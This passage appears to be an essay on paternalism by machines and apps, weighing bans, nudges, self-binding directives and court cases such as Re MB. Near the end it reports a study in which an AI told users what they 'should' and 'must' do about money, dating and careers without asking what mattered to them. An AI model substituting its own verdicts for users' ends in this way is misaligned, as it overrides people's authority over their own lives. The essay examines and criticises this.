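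A ban can do worse than a nudge because it treats people with different goals alike. Suppose a product has 100 users. Ninety would each be 5 units better off without it, while the other ten understand the danger and would each lose 30 units. A ban gains 450 units and loses 300, for a net gain of 150. A nudge that persuades 60 of the ninety to stop, and does not affect the ten, gains 300. If the ten would lose only 10 units each, the ban's net gain is 350, and it becomes the better policy. Conly's case therefore depends on how much the minority would lose, and a ban overrules the people who know this best.

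### What the planner does not know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman centre their case against paternalism on this ignorance. They argue that a planner needs to know what people truly want, how strong each bias is, how biases interact and what people already do to control them. Suppose an employee would do best to save €200 a month. Impatience lowers the amount by €50, but an exaggerated fear of poverty raises it by €50, so the employee saves the right amount. A machine that corrects only the impatience will raise the amount to €250 and make the decision worse.

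Rizzo and Whitman add that planners are human and have biases and interests too. Replacing an official with a program may not help, since people choose its data and goal, and several AI models accepted default options even more readily than human players did.

Their argument is strongest where the right answer depends on taste, and weak where it depends on arithmetic, as with the dominated health plans.

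Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the search for people's true preferences, thinks that people can reasonably want the opportunity to act on whatever preferences they turn out to have, even inconsistent ones. He argues that economists should advise people how to get what they want instead of telling a planner what to give them. This view fits someone who likes chocolate on some days and apples on others better than it fits someone who hates their own gambling and gets no benefit from another opportunity to do it. Sugden's view would still allow the gambler to ask a machine for help, which is very different from the machine helping unasked.

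### The insult in being helped

If a friend secretly cancels your risky investment, you may be angry even if it saves you a fortune. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin explained this in 2000 by pointing to the friend's motive. On her account, the friend substituted their judgment for yours on a matter that was yours to decide, which is disrespectful whether or not the investment would have failed. Jonathan Quong gave a similar account in 2011. He argued that paternalism rests on a negative judgment about someone's ability to make good decisions for themselves, and that it wrongs people by treating them as less than equals.

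These accounts explain something that a tally of benefits leaves out, and they distinguish between machines that the tally would treat alike. The case for an automatic brake is that every human needs time to react, which insults nobody in particular. But if a car takes over because its sensors have classified this driver as too upset to choose a route today, the takeover depends on exactly the kind of judgment that Quong describes, and the evidence for that judgment is poor.

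However, the judgment that someone will choose badly is sometimes true, and the person may even share it. People hand their car keys to a friend before they start drinking because they expect to judge badly later. Even when the judgment is wrong, the insult may matter little. If a stranger drags a swimmer out of a river, wrongly thinking he needs help, the swimmer has a complaint, but most people would want strangers to keep attempting rescues even if they sometimes make that mistake. The disrespect in steering people is better understood as an objection that can be outweighed than as a veto.

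### A nurse, a patient and a climber

A tired nurse means to give a patient 2.5 milligrams of a drug but sets the pump to 25. Like the man at the bridge, the nurse does not want what is about to happen. A pump that won't start at that dose corrects the means without changing the end. It also protects the patient, so even someone who rejects all paternalism can accept it. The nurse's tiredness hardly matters, because the pump can check the dose against the prescription and should also block the dose if an alert nurse enters it.

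It is harder to decide what should happen if the nurse confirms the dose. People who understand a risk to themselves can accept it, but a nurse cannot accept a risk for the patient. A fixed limit could also do harm, because a patient who has taken opioids for months may need a dose that would kill somebody else. Sending the decision to the prescriber or a second nurse allows for the dose being either a mistake or what the patient needs.

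The Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997) concerned a real patient who refused treatment in panic. She was about 23 and 40 weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first. Doctors put the baby's risk of death or brain damage in a normal birth at 50 percent. She wanted a caesarean and signed a consent form, but refused the anaesthetic because she had a phobia of needles. Over the next few days she signed again, refused again, agreed to have the anaesthetic by mask and then withdrew her consent. On the evening of 18 February, now in labour, she agreed once more and got onto the operating table, but pushed the mask away when she saw it.

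English law gives a competent adult the right to refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if the refusal will be fatal. To be competent, a patient has to understand, retain, believe and weigh the relevant information. A psychiatrist reported that the woman fully understood why she needed the operation, but that at the moment of panic her fear drove out everything else. A judge ruled that night that the doctors could operate and use reasonable force, and the Court of Appeal agreed. They did not need force. The next morning she signed another form, cooperated and gave birth to a healthy boy.

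University Hospital Southampton's *Needle phobia* explains that the court held that panic and irrationality may be symptoms of incapacity but do not amount to it by themselves. The best evidence was that she had repeatedly asked for the operation when no needle was in sight. Those requests would also be more useful to a machine than heart monitor readings, because a patient who rejects surgery on principle may be terrified too.

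In an earlier case, a woman in labour said she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought her competent, but a judge with very little time and information concluded that anyone who talked like that could not be weighing things properly. The Court of Appeal later questioned whether the evidence supported this. The judge had in effect treated her choice as proof that she could not choose, and a machine would make the same mistake if it classified every surprising decision as a symptom.

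The climber knows the ridge is icy and people have died there, but wants to go anyway. ScotWays, a charity that defends access to Scottish paths, quotes the British judge Lord Hoffmann as saying that if people want to climb mountains or go hang-gliding, "that is their affair". He was deciding what landowners owe their visitors, but a soft paternalist would apply the same principle to machines. A watch may warn the climber about the weather, check that the climber has understood and point out a safer way to the top, but then it should leave the climber alone. A racing heart is no reason to do more, since climbing causes it and it may be part of the appeal.

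A hard paternalist could reply that a life is an enormous good. But Arneson's own test also requires the interference to be slight, and stopping someone who has built a life around mountains is a serious interference. Danger to rescuers would be a better reason to stop the climber, though not a paternalistic one. Another would be a lack of oxygen at high altitude, which can impair judgment without the climber noticing.

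### Binding oneself in advance

The panicking patient might have avoided the court case by leaving instructions to carry on even if they pushed the mask away. Odysseus did something similar when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. This kind of consent seems to remove the objection to paternalism, because people who give it are overruling only themselves.

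Psychiatry has a modern version called a self-binding directive, in which a person agrees in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future crisis (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). Bipolar disorder suits the idea because severe episodes often recur, and between them people usually regain their ability to make decisions. They can learn from one episode what they will want in the next.

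*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of what people with the disorder think of these directives. Of 932 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis, 77 percent thought a self-binding directive was a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89 percent mentioned that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

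The 77 percent figure probably overstates support. Only about 6 percent of the charity mailing list completed the survey, and the question opened with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But many respondents knew what they would be agreeing to. More than a third of the supporters who gave reasons had been through compulsory detention, compared with a quarter of the opponents.

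Far more people approve of formal advance plans than make them. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two British surveys in which 11 to 17 percent of people with bipolar disorder had made a formal statement requesting treatment and 6 to 10 percent had made a formal decision to refuse it.

Of the 65 opponents of self-binding who gave reasons, 40 percent said that their thinking when unwell could be valid. The same objection applies to steering by machines. A person may have learned something they could not have known earlier, such as a drug's side effects, or may simply want something else. In a small 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that women tended to prefer childbirth without anaesthesia when asked a month beforehand, changed their minds during active labour, and returned to their original view a month after the birth. It is hard to say that the women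 in labour were mistaken, since only they could feel the pain.

Feinberg's theory favours the earlier self, because it gives people authority over their own future, including the authority to limit it. Mill was more hesitant. He held that nobody can sell themselves into slavery, because that would use freedom to abolish freedom, and he doubted that any promise should be irrevocable unless it concerned money. A self-binding directive is easier to defend than slavery, since it is temporary and is meant to restore the person's ability to choose. But Mill's doubt is a good reason to give the directive an expiry date and to let the person cancel it while calm.

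The hardest cases arise when the later self can still reason. Doctors often want to use a directive early, before an episode becomes severe, when the patient may still be competent. Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main obstacle to a workable law. The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects involuntary treatment altogether, but most of the survey's respondents evidently disagreed.

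The same problem arises when a machine responds to ordinary stress, which seldom makes anyone incompetent. Suppose an investor who once sold everything in a crash asks an app to block any such sale in future, and later tries to sell ten times. Eight of the attempts are driven by panic, and blocking each one saves €500. In the other two, the investor has lost a job and needs the money, and each block costs €C. The block is therefore worth €4,000 − 2C. Delaying each sale by a day and asking the reason might stop only six of the eight panic sales and cost €100 in each real emergency, which would make the delay worth €2,800. The block is better only if C is below 600, and an investor who cannot pay the rent may lose far more than that.

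It is therefore often safer to ask for a delay, unless waiting is itself dangerous. A delay also gives the person time to mention what has changed. Because circumstances can change, an instruction should describe the situation it is meant for as narrowly as possible. For example, "Do not let me sell because prices have fallen" would still allow a sale after the person loses a job, which "do not let me sell" would block.

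A person's later gratitude for being steered is no substitute for their consent. A young smoker may know that most older smokers wish they had never started, and choose to smoke anyway. As Arneson points out, a soft paternalist cannot justify banning the cigarettes by saying that the smoker will be thankful at sixty. Relying on predicted thanks is a further problem when a machine does the steering, because its influence on the person could help produce the gratitude it predicted.

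### What steering do people accept?

Most people have given no instructions, so designers may look to surveys instead. In 2016, Lucia Reisch and Sunstein reported strong majority support in six European countries for the kinds of nudge that democratic governments had adopted or were seriously considering, though support was noticeably lower in Hungary and Denmark. People's approval of a nudge depends partly on whether they approve of its goal. Dworkin cites experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which Americans on the left supported a kind of nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when the example served a conservative one, while those on the right did the reverse.

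People seem warier of machines that decide than of machines that advise. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. The participants were judging imaginary machines, several years before chatbots became common. F-16 pilots, who used a real one, reported trusting it more over the years.

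Some people now ask AI for more direction than a cautious designer would want it to give. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI, describes users who repeatedly sought its permission for decisions about money, dating and careers, and asked whether they were doing the right thing. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what mattered to them, and many adopted its verdicts as their own standards.

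These users consented, so the AI was not acting paternalistically by Dworkin's definition. But it was still correcting their ends, with less information about their lives than a friend would have. An AI can ask someone what they want from an evening before telling them how to spend it. This takes one more question, and the person can still ask for advice after answering.
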